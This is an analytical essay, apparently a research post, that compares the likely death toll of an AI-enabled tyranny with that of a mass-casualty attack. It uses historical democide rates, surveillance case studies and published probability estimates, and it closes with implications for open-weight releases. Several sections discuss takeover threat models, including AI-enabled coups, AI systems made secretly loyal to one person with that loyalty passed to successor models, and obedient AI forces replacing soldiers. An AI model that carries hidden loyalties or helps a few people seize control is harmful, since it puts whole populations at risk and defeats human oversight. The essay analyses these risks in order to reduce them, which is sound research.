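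The comparison makes modern governments look less deadly than they are, because the Uppsala definition excludes people killed in state custody. It would leave out most of Stalin's executions and the prisoners killed at S-21. It also leaves out the detainees who died in Syrian prisons under Bashar al-Assad. Human Rights Watch counted at least 6,786 of them in photographs that a defector smuggled out in 2013. Governments can also use militias to kill people, and those deaths may not be attributed to the government.

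The count also excludes deaths from hunger. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022, the government and its allies blocked food and medicine for long periods. Researchers at Ghent University estimated that several hundred thousand civilians died, most of them from hunger or lack of medical care.

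## Whether a tyranny equipped with AI would kill more or fewer people

AI could make a tyranny more or less deadly, and the same capability can often do both. Surveillance systems in today's autocracies have led mainly to arrests and mass detention. Much more capable AI could remove several deterrents to mass killing, namely rulers' reliance on soldiers who may disobey, their economic need for workers, and the threat of foreign military intervention. Much would still depend on what a ruler wanted, because removing these deterrents would not give him a reason to kill.

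### Forces that do not refuse orders

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI systems that surpass top human experts and can control robots able to replace soldiers. Even a dictator now relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. That check would disappear if AI systems loyal only to him took over their jobs. He could then replace even his closest allies, which the researchers warn "could lead to atrocities".

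They describe two ways this might come about. In a crisis, an army might rush to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which to obey if they conflict. Or the head of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to him and have each generation pass that loyalty on to the next, including the systems the military eventually buys.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there is a limit to how inhumanely most people will treat others. Amodei thinks an autocracy that used AI instead would have no such limit.

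But human reluctance saved few of the people whom the four regimes killed. In *Ordinary Men*, Browning describes a German police battalion of about 500 men sent to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, in July 1942. Their commander excused anyone who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen men stepped out at first, and although others dropped out later, the battalion killed some 1,500 people that day.

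Refusal has mattered more when a regime needed troops to put down large crowds. Romania's army changed sides in December 1989, and the government fell within days. But refusal does not always work. That spring, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, and the army replaced him and cleared the city anyway. Machines that always follow orders would therefore probably do more to keep a regime in power than to increase the number of people it could kill in a year. They might even prevent some massacres, because people have less reason to protest if they know the army will never change sides.

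AI forces would not have to be obedient. Forethought's researchers want military systems that sometimes refuse orders, even when a commander insists the orders are legal. A robot built that way might refuse more reliably than Browning's policemen did, but someone could retrain it to obey.

For now, AI mostly helps governments watch the people who enforce their orders. Han Zhang describes a two-layer panopticon, in which digital tools monitor citizens and also check that local police are patrolling and reporting, according to *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), a Brown University summary of his research. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use AI to root out officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, is more doubtful, because even a regime that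 can see everything needs people to use force, and they can shirk, defect or disobey.

### Rulers who do not need workers or taxpayers

Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) explains why stable dictatorships seldom use large-scale, indiscriminate repression. Such repression can bring foreign sanctions, lower economic output, provoke mass protest and split the ruling elite. Advanced AI could reduce all four risks. A dominant state could ignore sanctions, an automated economy would not need the labor of those killed, loyal forces could suppress protests, and AI officials would not form factions.

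Forethought warns that strikes, one of the public's means of resistance, would lose their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, says that organised workers have sometimes helped to end a dictatorship, as in Tunisia after 2011, where the General Labour Union pressed the new government to become democratic.

States that live on oil revenue are the nearest existing case, because their rulers also depend little on their subjects' work or taxes. Most have not massacred their people. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits, while Equatorial Guinea's rulers have left much of the population poor. Iraq under Saddam Hussein was an exception, killing at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988. Oil states are an imperfect guide, though, because they still need human soldiers and foreign customers.

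Rulers' dependence on their subjects has also led to deaths. Stalin and Mao took grain from starving peasants partly to feed industrial workers and pay for imported machinery. The Gulag's administrators and the Khmer Rouge worked people to death because they wanted the output. A ruler whose machines made everything would have little reason to do either. The greater danger would be neglect, because people without wages or farms would depend on the ruler for food, much as Chinese peasants depended on the communal kitchens, and he would lose nothing by letting the supply fail.

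### Finding enemies without killing whole categories

In Gregory, Schröder and Sonin's model, a dictator kills whole categories of people because he cannot identify his enemies. The model implies that better surveillance should save lives, but it also shows how automation could cancel that gain.

In the earlier invented example, 6,000 of 100,000 former landowners are real enemies. If a surveillance system flags 95% of the enemies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 10,400 people and leaves 300 enemies among the other 89,600, or about one in 300. The table shows how many people a purely calculating dictator would kill. His decision depends on how the harm a surviving enemy could do him compares with the loss of a worker.

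| Situation (invented figures) | Harm from one enemy, in lost workers | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| No surveillance | 20 | 100,000 |
| Surveillance | 20 | 10,400 |
| Surveillance, and machines make each worker worth a twentieth as much | 400 | 100,000 |
| Surveillance, and loyal forces reduce the harm an enemy can do to a twentieth | 1 | 0 |
| Surveillance and both of these changes | 20 | 10,400 |

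In the third row, the dictator gains by killing any group in which more than one person in 400 is an enemy. Even among the people the system cleared, the share of enemies is above that limit, so he kills everyone. In the fourth row, an enemy can do no more harm than the loss of a worker, so killing gains him nothing.

The example suggests that surveillance alone matters less than how secure the ruler feels and how much he values his subjects. If he neither feared people nor needed them, the calculation would give him little reason to kill them or to keep them alive, and his choice would depend on his beliefs about them. The model leaves out imprisonment and does not apply to the Holocaust.

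### Evidence from China and Syria

Some historical evidence supports the hope that surveillance replaces terror. Xu cites Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon's comparison of Iraq and communist Bulgaria, which found that Bulgaria's secret police moved from mass repression to surveillance and targeted repression as they gathered more detailed information about individuals.

Xu's own research is less encouraging. In 2001 China's central government approved the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system for the police. The first phase built population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance, and the second focused on street cameras. Because counties completed their systems at different times, Xu could use difference-in-differences, comparing how counties changed once they had a system with how other counties changed over the same period.

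After counties installed the system, they spent more on public security and less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. They also held more political prisoners. Xu argues that a dictator who cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones has to buy support with benefits for everybody, and that arresting the radicals is cheaper once he can identify them.

On this evidence, surveillance in a stable dictatorship replaces public services rather than terror. Cutting those services could kill people, for instance through worse health care, but Xu did not measure deaths. He also limits his theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on revenue from resources such as oil. It may not apply to a ruler funded by the output of machines, since he could afford both surveillance and public services.

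Anita Gohdes studied how government killings in the Syrian civil war varied with internet access, which let the state monitor its opponents online. She classified reports of individual deaths by whether the government had targeted a particular person. In her early figures (Gohdes 2014), about one in four killings was targeted in governorates with full access, compared with fewer than one in ten in governorates with none.

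These shares do not show whether surveillance reduced the total number of killings. Suppose a province without internet access has 100 targeted killings and 900 untargeted ones. If access let the government avoid 600 of the untargeted killings, the total would fall to 400 and one in four would be targeted. The share would also be one in four if access instead helped the government find and kill 200 more opponents while untargeted killings stayed at 900, but the total would rise to 1,200.

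Gohdes also found that the government killed significantly more people during network blackouts, especially where its forces directly faced the opposition, as she explains on the political science site Good Authority. The CPH Tech Policy Brief on her later book reports that nationwide shutdowns coincide with more state repression worldwide. This pattern suggests that a state will give up online surveillance when it wants to disrupt its opponents and use force more widely. The blackouts may not have caused the killing, since a government may impose one because it is about to attack.

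### Mass detention in Xinjiang

Xinjiang is the strongest evidence that a government with detailed information about individuals may still persecute a whole category of people. The Chinese authorities use facial recognition at checkpoints and mosques, collect biometric data and require people to install apps that search their phones, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2021). A police database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), combines this information and identifies people for investigation. *The role of AI in China's crackdown on Uighurs* (Yang, 2019) reports that the government had detained about 1.8 million members of the region's Muslim minority, though other estimates are nearer one million.

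According to a leaked bulletin in the China Cables, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to re-education camps and held another 706 on criminal charges, together about two-thirds of those flagged.

The system's data collection was sophisticated, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that investigators found simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined who was detained. The police also used algorithms designed to recognise Uyghurs by their appearance. The state was therefore using its data to act on a suspicion of Uyghurs as a group, and a more accurate model would not have changed that aim.

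Former detainees in Xinjiang have described torture and deaths in custody, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people died. But there is no evidence of mass executions or of a death rate like the wartime Gulag's. The government also imposed sterilisation and birth control on many women, and the region's official birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019. A count of democide would leave out these measures because it includes only killings, but a tyranny can try to destroy a people while killing few of them.

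### Six systems, one of them lethal

Sania and colleagues compared the IJOP with five other AI systems, using investigations, procurement notices, leaked material and official statements to trace each system's development. Moscow's Sfera lets metro passengers pay by facial recognition. The police also used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, according to figures for 2022, and previous protesters reported being arrested ahead of public holidays. Such repression might replace killing, since the police prevented demonstrations they might otherwise have broken up by force.

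Lavender, the Israeli military's system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, was the only one of the six that led directly to deaths. It had an error rate of about 10%. The army said that analysts checked whether each target met the requirements of international law, but investigative reports found that they spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. The system also treated frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, although people in a war zone often have to change both.

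Israel held competitive elections, so Lavender also shows that lethal use of AI does not require a dictatorship. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation to study, so their sample cannot show how often states use AI to kill. They conclude that AI can enable authoritarian practices without being highly capable. Lavender supports this, because the army kept human checks in place and they still failed.

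### The limits of authoritarian AI

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that no surveillance system can free a ruler from uncertainty. He must decide how suspicious someone has to look before the police act. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may turn against the regime, while a high one lets real opponents escape. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

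The problem is worst when real threats are rare. Suppose that 10,000 of a country's 100 million adults are dangerous to the regime. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 9,000 dangerous people and about a million innocent ones. A stricter setting that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% will flag only about 100,000 innocent people but miss 4,000 dangerous ones. If the police only interview the people flagged, the errors are a nuisance, but if they shoot everyone flagged at the first setting, they will kill more people than Stalin's police did in 1937–38.

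Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's zero-COVID policy. For almost three years, local officials enforced strict lockdowns. Protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government abruptly lifted most controls. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and loosening "threshold whiplash", and it can itself be deadly. Xiao and colleagues, in *JAMA Network Open* (2023), estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the two months after the change. Many of those who died would have caught the virus eventually, but better preparation could have saved some of them.

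They also think regimes exaggerate what their surveillance systems can detect, which a University of Georgia summary of the article calls the "panopticon bluff". People can evade surveillance by changing their behaviour or using coded language, and they fear it less once they know its limits.

Better data could reduce both kinds of error without eliminating the dilemma. More importantly, the dilemma restrains a ruler only if he has to worry about angering innocent people. With forces that never disobey, he could choose the low threshold and accept the protests, and his mistakes would then threaten his subjects more than him.

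The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier see a different limit. They argue in *Foreign Affairs* (autumn 2026) that AI lets autocrats deal with disloyal subordinates by watching them more closely or replacing them with machines. China tried closer monitoring with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for corruption. Local governments resented it so much that they began to roll it back in 2019.

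A ruler who replaces subordinates with AI systems comes to depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain them, and he usually cannot judge their work. The engineers could delay a warning or alter the list of people to arrest without his noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes overthrew them. Gunitsky adds that most autocracies will have to rent their systems from foreign companies, whose governments can cut off access.

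An engineer who secretly removes names from an arrest list could save lives, as a reluctant soldier might have done. But a ruler who fears his engineers has a new reason for purges. Engineers' ability to restrain a ruler is also likely to weaken as AI takes over more technical work. Gunitsky and Schneier assume that AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, whereas Forethought's researchers consider AI that surpasses those engineers. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to because they apply to different stages of the technology.

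### Better information about harvests

AI might save the most lives by preventing famines. Satellites and sensors can estimate a harvest without relying on frightened officials, so they would have exposed the false reports that Chinese provinces sent to Beijing in 1958. Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas caused 32% to 43% of the deaths in Mao's famine, or about 10 to 13 million of some 30 million. Accurate, up-to-date forecasts might have prevented those deaths if the government had acted on them.

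It is doubtful that Mao would have acted, since he punished criticism of his policies even after he knew that people were hungry. Officials under both Mao and Stalin also searched homes for hidden food. A state with better sensors could use them to relieve a shortage, but it could also use them to find and take grain that those searches missed.

AI can also make a ruler's information worse. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization, Optimized* quotes an argument by Henry Farrell and two other scholars that AI can harm autocracies by reinforcing "their own ideologies and fantasies". A model trained on censored news and inflated statistics might have confirmed Mao's belief in record harvests. Satellite images would be harder to falsify than official reports, but somebody would still have to tell the ruler what they showed.

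### Persuasion in place of force

In an article excerpted by CNAS (2020), a Washington research institute, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright argue that a state may not need violence to make people obey if they assume it is watching them. Their argument fits the trend Guriev and Treisman describe, in which dictators increasingly rely on manipulation instead of terror. AI would make propaganda cheaper to produce and easier to tailor to each person.

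In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) found some support for this in China. Surveillance encouraged routine compliance because people regulated their own behaviour and watched one another, but the effect faded as they got used to the surveillance and revised their view of the risks. A regime may therefore need to punish people occasionally to keep the threat credible. In the theoretical study *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong argues that surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also encourage dissent by giving citizens an opportunity to coordinate.

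A report for V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, found that dictatorships use digital repression to make their existing methods more effective, not to replace them. Persuasion saves lives if it makes violence unnecessary, but it can also lead to more deaths by preparing people to kill, as Nazi propaganda did, or by hiding a famine from those who might object.

### Longer rule and no outside power

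A tyranny that lasts longer has more time to kill. Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian regimes failed to last because later leaders lost their commitment to the ideology and freer societies abroad offered an attractive alternative. He suggested that new technology could help a regime detect sceptics before they rose to power, and that a totalitarian world government could remain closed and stagnate without falling behind, since it would have no outside competitors. Clare extends this argument to AI.

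Dictatorships have already become more durable. Since 2000, the typical one has lasted nearly 25 years, up from about ten between 1946 and 2000, according to figures by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright cited in Democracy Digest. The V-Dem report also links digital repression to longer rule but does not establish causation. Many dictators turned away from open violence over the same period, so longer rule has not so far meant more killing.

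Over any ordinary lifetime, the rate of killing matters more than its duration. A government that killed 100,000 people a year, more than Rummel's figures imply for China in the decade or so after Mao, would need 350 years to kill as many people as died under Mao. The larger risk from long rule is that a quiet regime turns violent again. If the chance of a new campaign of mass killing were 1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one would be 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century.

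Entrenchment could also preserve a regime at its worst. In the Soviet Union and China, new leaders helped make the decline in killing last. An AI system that kept a dead ruler's policies in force would prevent new leaders from doing this. But a change of leader can make matters worse, as it did when Stalin succeeded Lenin. Much of the decline in killing also came while Stalin and Mao were still alive.

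If one state dominated the world, no foreign army could stop it the way the Allies stopped Hitler and Vietnam stopped Pol Pot. Refugees would have nowhere to go. But foreign armies rarely invade to prevent massacres. Vietnam invaded mainly because the Khmer Rouge had attacked its territory. A state without rivals would also have no need to starve its peasants to pay for weapons, and no reason to kill suspected traitors before a war, as Stalin may have done in 1937.

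### War on the way to dominance

War is the most familiar route to mass killing, and a contest for control of advanced AI could start one. Forethought's researchers think that rapid progress in AI might give one country extreme dominance over all others, so whoever seized power there in a coup could end up controlling the world. Rival countries that expected this might attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

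A takeover could also be quick and nearly bloodless. The researchers point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Someone with a large enough lead might disable an opponent's weapons before a war began. A bloodless takeover requires an advantage that is overwhelming and stays hidden until it is too late to respond. A smaller or more visible lead increases the risk of war and of the massacres that often accompany it.

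### Conditions for mass death and for a low-death tyranny

A ruler would be most dangerous if his ideology marked some group as an enemy or as worthless. Loyal AI forces, an automated economy and the absence of foreign rivals would remove the usual reasons for restraint, and accurate surveillance would help him find everyone in the group. Mass death would also be likely if he gained power through a major war. And if his subjects depended on him for food, he could cause a famine without wanting to kill anyone, by ignoring reports that supplies had failed.

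A tyranny would most plausibly kill few people if its ruler wants only to keep power, gains it without a war and feels secure. He could then arrest a small number of opponents and control what everyone else reads. An automated economy might make food so cheap that even a slight concern for his people, or for his reputation, would be enough for him to keep them fed. Today's surveillance states, including Russia and most of China, are closer to this case than to Stalin's regime, but they still depend on human workers and soldiers. An AI-enabled tyranny might depend on neither, so the record of today's states is only weak evidence of how many people it would kill.

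## Setting the toll of a tyranny beside the toll of an attack

At Stalin's rate of killing, a tyranny over the whole world would cause about 580 million deaths in 25 years, more than eleven times as many as the 1918 influenza. A tyranny over a single country of 300 million people would cause about 22 million, fewer than half as many as the influenza. Comparing the risk of a tyranny with that of an attack requires the probability of each, and nobody has reliable estimates of those. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much more likely the less deadly danger would have to be for the expected tolls to match.

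The formula is:

expected deaths = probability of the tyranny × population it rules × annual death rate from democide × years of killing

The death rate is again deaths divided by average population and by years of rule. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a tyranny that rules 300 million people and kills 0.3% of them a year for 25 years. The expected death toll is 0.01 × 300 million × 0.003 × 25, or 225,000. This figure averages a 99% chance that nobody dies this way with a 1% chance that 22.5 million people do.

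### The four regimes' rates

The table uses the central estimate of each regime's toll. The average populations are rough assumptions, except for Cambodia's. The figure for Germany is well below the 250 million people the Nazis ruled at their height, because they ruled little more than Germany itself for about half of their time in power.

| Regime | Average population (millions) | Years | Annual rate, with famine | Annual rate, without famine |
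|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union under Stalin | 175 | 24 | 0.29% | 0.10% |
| China under Mao | 700 | 27 | 0.19% | 0.05% |
| Nazi Germany | 130 | 12 | 0.96% | 0.82% |
| Democratic Kampuchea | 7.2 | 3.73 | 7.0% | 4.4% |

Anyone who regards the famines as blunders should use the last column, which lowers Stalin's rate by about two-thirds and Mao's by about three-quarters.

### One country and the whole world

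The next table applies the death rates that include famine to a tyranny that lasts a century, over either 300 million or 8 billion people. In the "constant" columns, the rate stays the same throughout. In the "falling" columns, the rate drops after 25 years to 0.01% a year, roughly what Rummel's figures imply for China in the decade after Mao. Cambodia's rate applies only for the 3.73 years that the regime lasted, then drops to 0.01%.

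The last row is for a tyranny that kills very few people. The assumed rate is one death per million people a year, which is about the rate at which East Germany's border guards and courts killed people in a population of some 17 million.

| Deaths in a century (millions) | Country, constant | Country, falling | World, constant | World, falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin's rate | 87 | 24 | 2,300 | 640 |
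| Mao's rate | 57 | 17 | 1,500 | 440 |
| Hitler's rate | 290 | 74 | 7,700 | 2,000 |
| Cambodia's rate | impossible | 81 | impossible | 2,200 |
| Almost no killing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

"Impossible" means that the formula gives more deaths than there would be people to kill. The formula assumes that births keep the population constant, which is reasonable at Mao's rate but absurd at Cambodia's. Even a century at Hitler's rate would kill almost as many people as were alive at the start.

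The death rate affects the toll most. It varies by a factor of almost 40 among the four regimes, and Stalin's rate is 2,900 times that of the tyranny with almost no killing. Extending the tyranny from the country to the whole world multiplies the toll by 27, while assuming that the killing falls after 25 years divides a century's toll at Stalin's rate by less than four. Whether a tyranny would last 50 years or 100 therefore matters much less than whether it would kill people on a large scale.

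This also means the probability in the formula must be the probability of a tyranny that kills at the chosen rate. If nine out of ten world tyrannies killed almost nobody and the tenth killed at Stalin's falling rate, the average toll would be about 65 million, and nearly all of it would come from the tenth.

### Why Cambodia's rate does not carry over to the world

A world regime that killed 7% of its population a year would kill 560 million people annually. Every six weeks, it would kill as many people as Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot did together. The Khmer Rouge ruled fewer people than live in some cities today, and for less than four years. No government has come near a rate of 7% a year in a large population.

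Regimes ruling more than 100 million people have killed at most a little over 1% of them a year. China reached about 1.1% during the four worst years of the famine, and Germany reached a similar rate during the war. Four years at 1% would kill about 320 million people worldwide. This figure is an extrapolation from those cases, but only in population size.

Even the lower rates may not carry over to a world regime. Among the four regimes, the larger the population, the lower the rate. The number of people killed per year varies much less, from 0.5 million in the Soviet Union and Cambodia to 1.3 million in China. If something limits how many people a government can kill in a year, such as the number of police it can trust or the speed at which it can reorganise agriculture, a world regime might kill 1.3 million people a year, as Mao's did. Over 25 years that would be about 32 million deaths,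 compared with 380 million if it killed the same share of its population each year as Mao's regime did.

Four regimes are too few to show which assumption is better. A limit that depends on trusted police would also matter less to a ruler with AI forces. But anyone who multiplies a historical rate by 8 billion assumes that no such limit exists, and that assumption alone makes the toll at Mao's rate twelve times as high.

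### How large an attack?

"Mass-casualty attack" can refer to events of very different sizes. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terror event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. An attack that killed 50 million people, as the 1918 influenza did, would be a million times deadlier than that minimum. If it killed the same share of the world's population as the influenza, 2.7%, it would kill about 216 million people today.

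In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asks whether the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and some metal. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it, and banning glass would be impractical.

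According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point face almost certain devastation unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing forbidden things, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. Leaving it would require much stronger policing or global governance, or both.

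Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. He chose a threshold short of extinction to find out when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

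The paper's argument is conditional, so 80,000 Hours thinks some people are mistaken to read it as a case for a global surveillance state. Bostrom also lists narrower precautions. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Such a measure could make an attack less likely without giving anyone much power over the public.

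Such outcomes can also be ranked by whether humanity could recover from them. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of humanity but allows recovery. They class a permanent totalitarian regime as existential, alongside extinction, because humanity could never recover its potential. On their scale, a permanent tyranny that killed no one would be worse than a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions. The expected-deaths formula leaves out freedom and the long-term future, so it would rank the pandemic as worse.

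### Would the law count killing by a state?

Two American state laws define catastrophe for AI developers. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. The developer's model must contribute materially to the harm in one of three ways:

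- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition would cover some killing by a state. It does not depend on who releases a pathogen, so an attack by a foreign government would count, just as one by a terrorist would. A massacre of a crowd by robots acting without human oversight could also qualify, unless it was a lawful activity of the US federal government, which the act excludes.

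It would probably not cover most of what the four regimes did. A police force that used AI to choose whom to arrest, and then had its own officers shoot them, would not fit any of the three routes. Nor would a famine, or deaths spread over thousands of villages and several years, because there would be no single incident.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set a higher threshold than California's law, at 100 deaths or serious injuries. It covered similar causes of harm, namely weapons of mass destruction and criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention. Later amendments moved the law closer to California's. Both laws place duties on companies and were not meant to restrain governments. A company could comply fully with both after assessing the possible toll of an attack but not that of a tyranny.

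### The ratio at which the two are equal

The expected tolls are equal when:

probability of the tyranny ÷ probability of the attack = deaths in the attack ÷ deaths under the tyranny

The table shows how many times more likely the tyranny must be than the attack for the two to have the same expected death toll. Both probabilities must cover the same period. Each tyranny in the table lasts a century, and the death rate falls over time in those that kill on a large scale.

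| Tyranny | Attack kills 50 million | Attack kills 216 million | Attack kills 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country, Stalin's rate | 2.1 | 9 | 50 |
| World, Stalin's rate | 0.08 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| World, Hitler's rate | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| World, almost no killing | 63 | 270 | 1,500 |

A world tyranny that killed at Stalin's rate would cause as many expected deaths as an attack with the influenza's toll if it were a thirteenth as likely as the attack. A tyranny that killed at the same rate in one country would have to be about twice as likely as the attack. A world regime that could kill only as many people a year as Mao's did, and only for 25 years, would have to be 1.5 times as likely.

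The ratios also apply to Bostrom's problem. Suppose stronger global policing would remove a 1% chance of an attack that killed 1.2 billion people. Counting only deaths, the policing would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of a world tyranny with Stalin's death rate by more than 1.9 percentage points.

### Three published probabilities

Each of the following estimates is largely guesswork, and each concerns a different event.

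80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century to get about a 0.3% chance of an entrenched tyranny: a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. If every such tyranny ruled the world and killed at Stalin's falling rate, the expected toll would be 2 million deaths, the same as from a 4% chance of an attack that killed 50 million. If each ruled only a single country of 300 million, the toll would be about 75,000, the same as from a 0.15% chance of that attack.

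The 0.3% covers only regimes that entrench themselves, which neither the Khmer Rouge nor the Nazis did. It excludes the chance that someone uses AI to set up a murderous regime that falls within a decade, and that chance could well be larger.

Caplan puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more at 5%, a figure he repeats on Econlib. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century, close to the 80,000 Hours figure. But a regime that lasted so long would kill many people even at a low annual rate. If it killed at Stalin's rate for its first 25 years and then killed 0.01% of the population a year, or 800,000 people, the later deaths would match the earlier ones after 725 years. Its toll over a millennium would be about 1.4 billion, so a 5% chance of it implies 68 million expected deaths.

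Caplan's 5% estimate depends heavily on how many independent countries remain. According to 80,000 Hours, he would lower it to 0.1% if the number does not fall, and raise it to 25% if only one remains. He therefore thinks that people who want to unite the world against catastrophic risks may be creating a greater one. However, some of the 250-fold difference reflects causation in the other direction, since a totalitarian state could create a single country by conquering the others.

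The highest of the three figures comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems faithfully carry out their controllers' wishes. The margins of error are large, and the figures combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%.

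The formula needs the probability of a regime that kills, but the 23% covers only control by a few people. 80,000 Hours describes extreme power concentration as a situation in which a small number of people could make all the important decisions about the future, and those people might decide to kill nobody. The 23% therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that the two assumptions behind it hold and by the chance that the group kills on a large scale. If those chances were 50% and 10%, numbers chosen only for illustration, the result would be about 1.2%, or some 7 million expected deaths at Stalin's falling rate worldwide.

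### What this means for open weights

Publishing a model's weights, the parameters that determine how it behaves, lets anyone with suitable hardware run and modify it. This makes AI harder for one group to monopolise but also helps attackers, and 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* acknowledges that the benefit has to be weighed against the risk.

The historical tolls matter to the decision whether to publish a model only to the extent that publishing it changes the probability of an attack or a tyranny. A world tyranny might kill 640 million people, but that is not a reason to publish the model if doing so would not change the chance of such a tyranny.

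Suppose that publishing a model raised the chance of an attack that killed 50 million people by 0.1 percentage points, adding 50,000 expected deaths. If every world tyranny killed at Stalin's falling rate, publication would have to lower the chance of one by about 0.008 percentage points to offset those deaths. That is one-fortieth of the 0.3% chance that 80,000 Hours estimates. If only one in ten world tyrannies killed at that rate, publication would have to lower the 0.3% by a quarter. If the tyranny ruled only one country, publication would have to lower it by two-thirds, even if every such tyranny killed at Stalin's rate.

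How much publishing a model raises the chance of an attack depends on what would happen if it weren't published. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that developers who control all access to a model can combine several layers of safeguards to make it very, though not perfectly, secure against misuse. He expects most of the serious threats to come from open-weight models, which are hard to safeguard, and from closed models with poor safeguards. If a model of similar ability is already public, publishing another adds little to the danger and does little to prevent a monopoly.

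It is harder to tell whether publishing a model's weights would make a tyranny less likely, and by how much. Citizens and smaller states with open models would depend less on whoever controls the best closed one. But a group with far more computing power could run more copies of the same model, or train a better one. An autocrat who now rents AI from foreign companies could also use published weights without fear that a foreign government would cut him off.

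An attack could make a tyranny more likely. In Bostrom's imaginary world, the public accepts informant networks, police raids and on-the-spot executions after bombs have destroyed a few cities. If people responded to an engineered pandemic in the same way, a release that made the pandemic more likely could also make tyranny more likely, and there would be no trade-off between the two risks to calculate.
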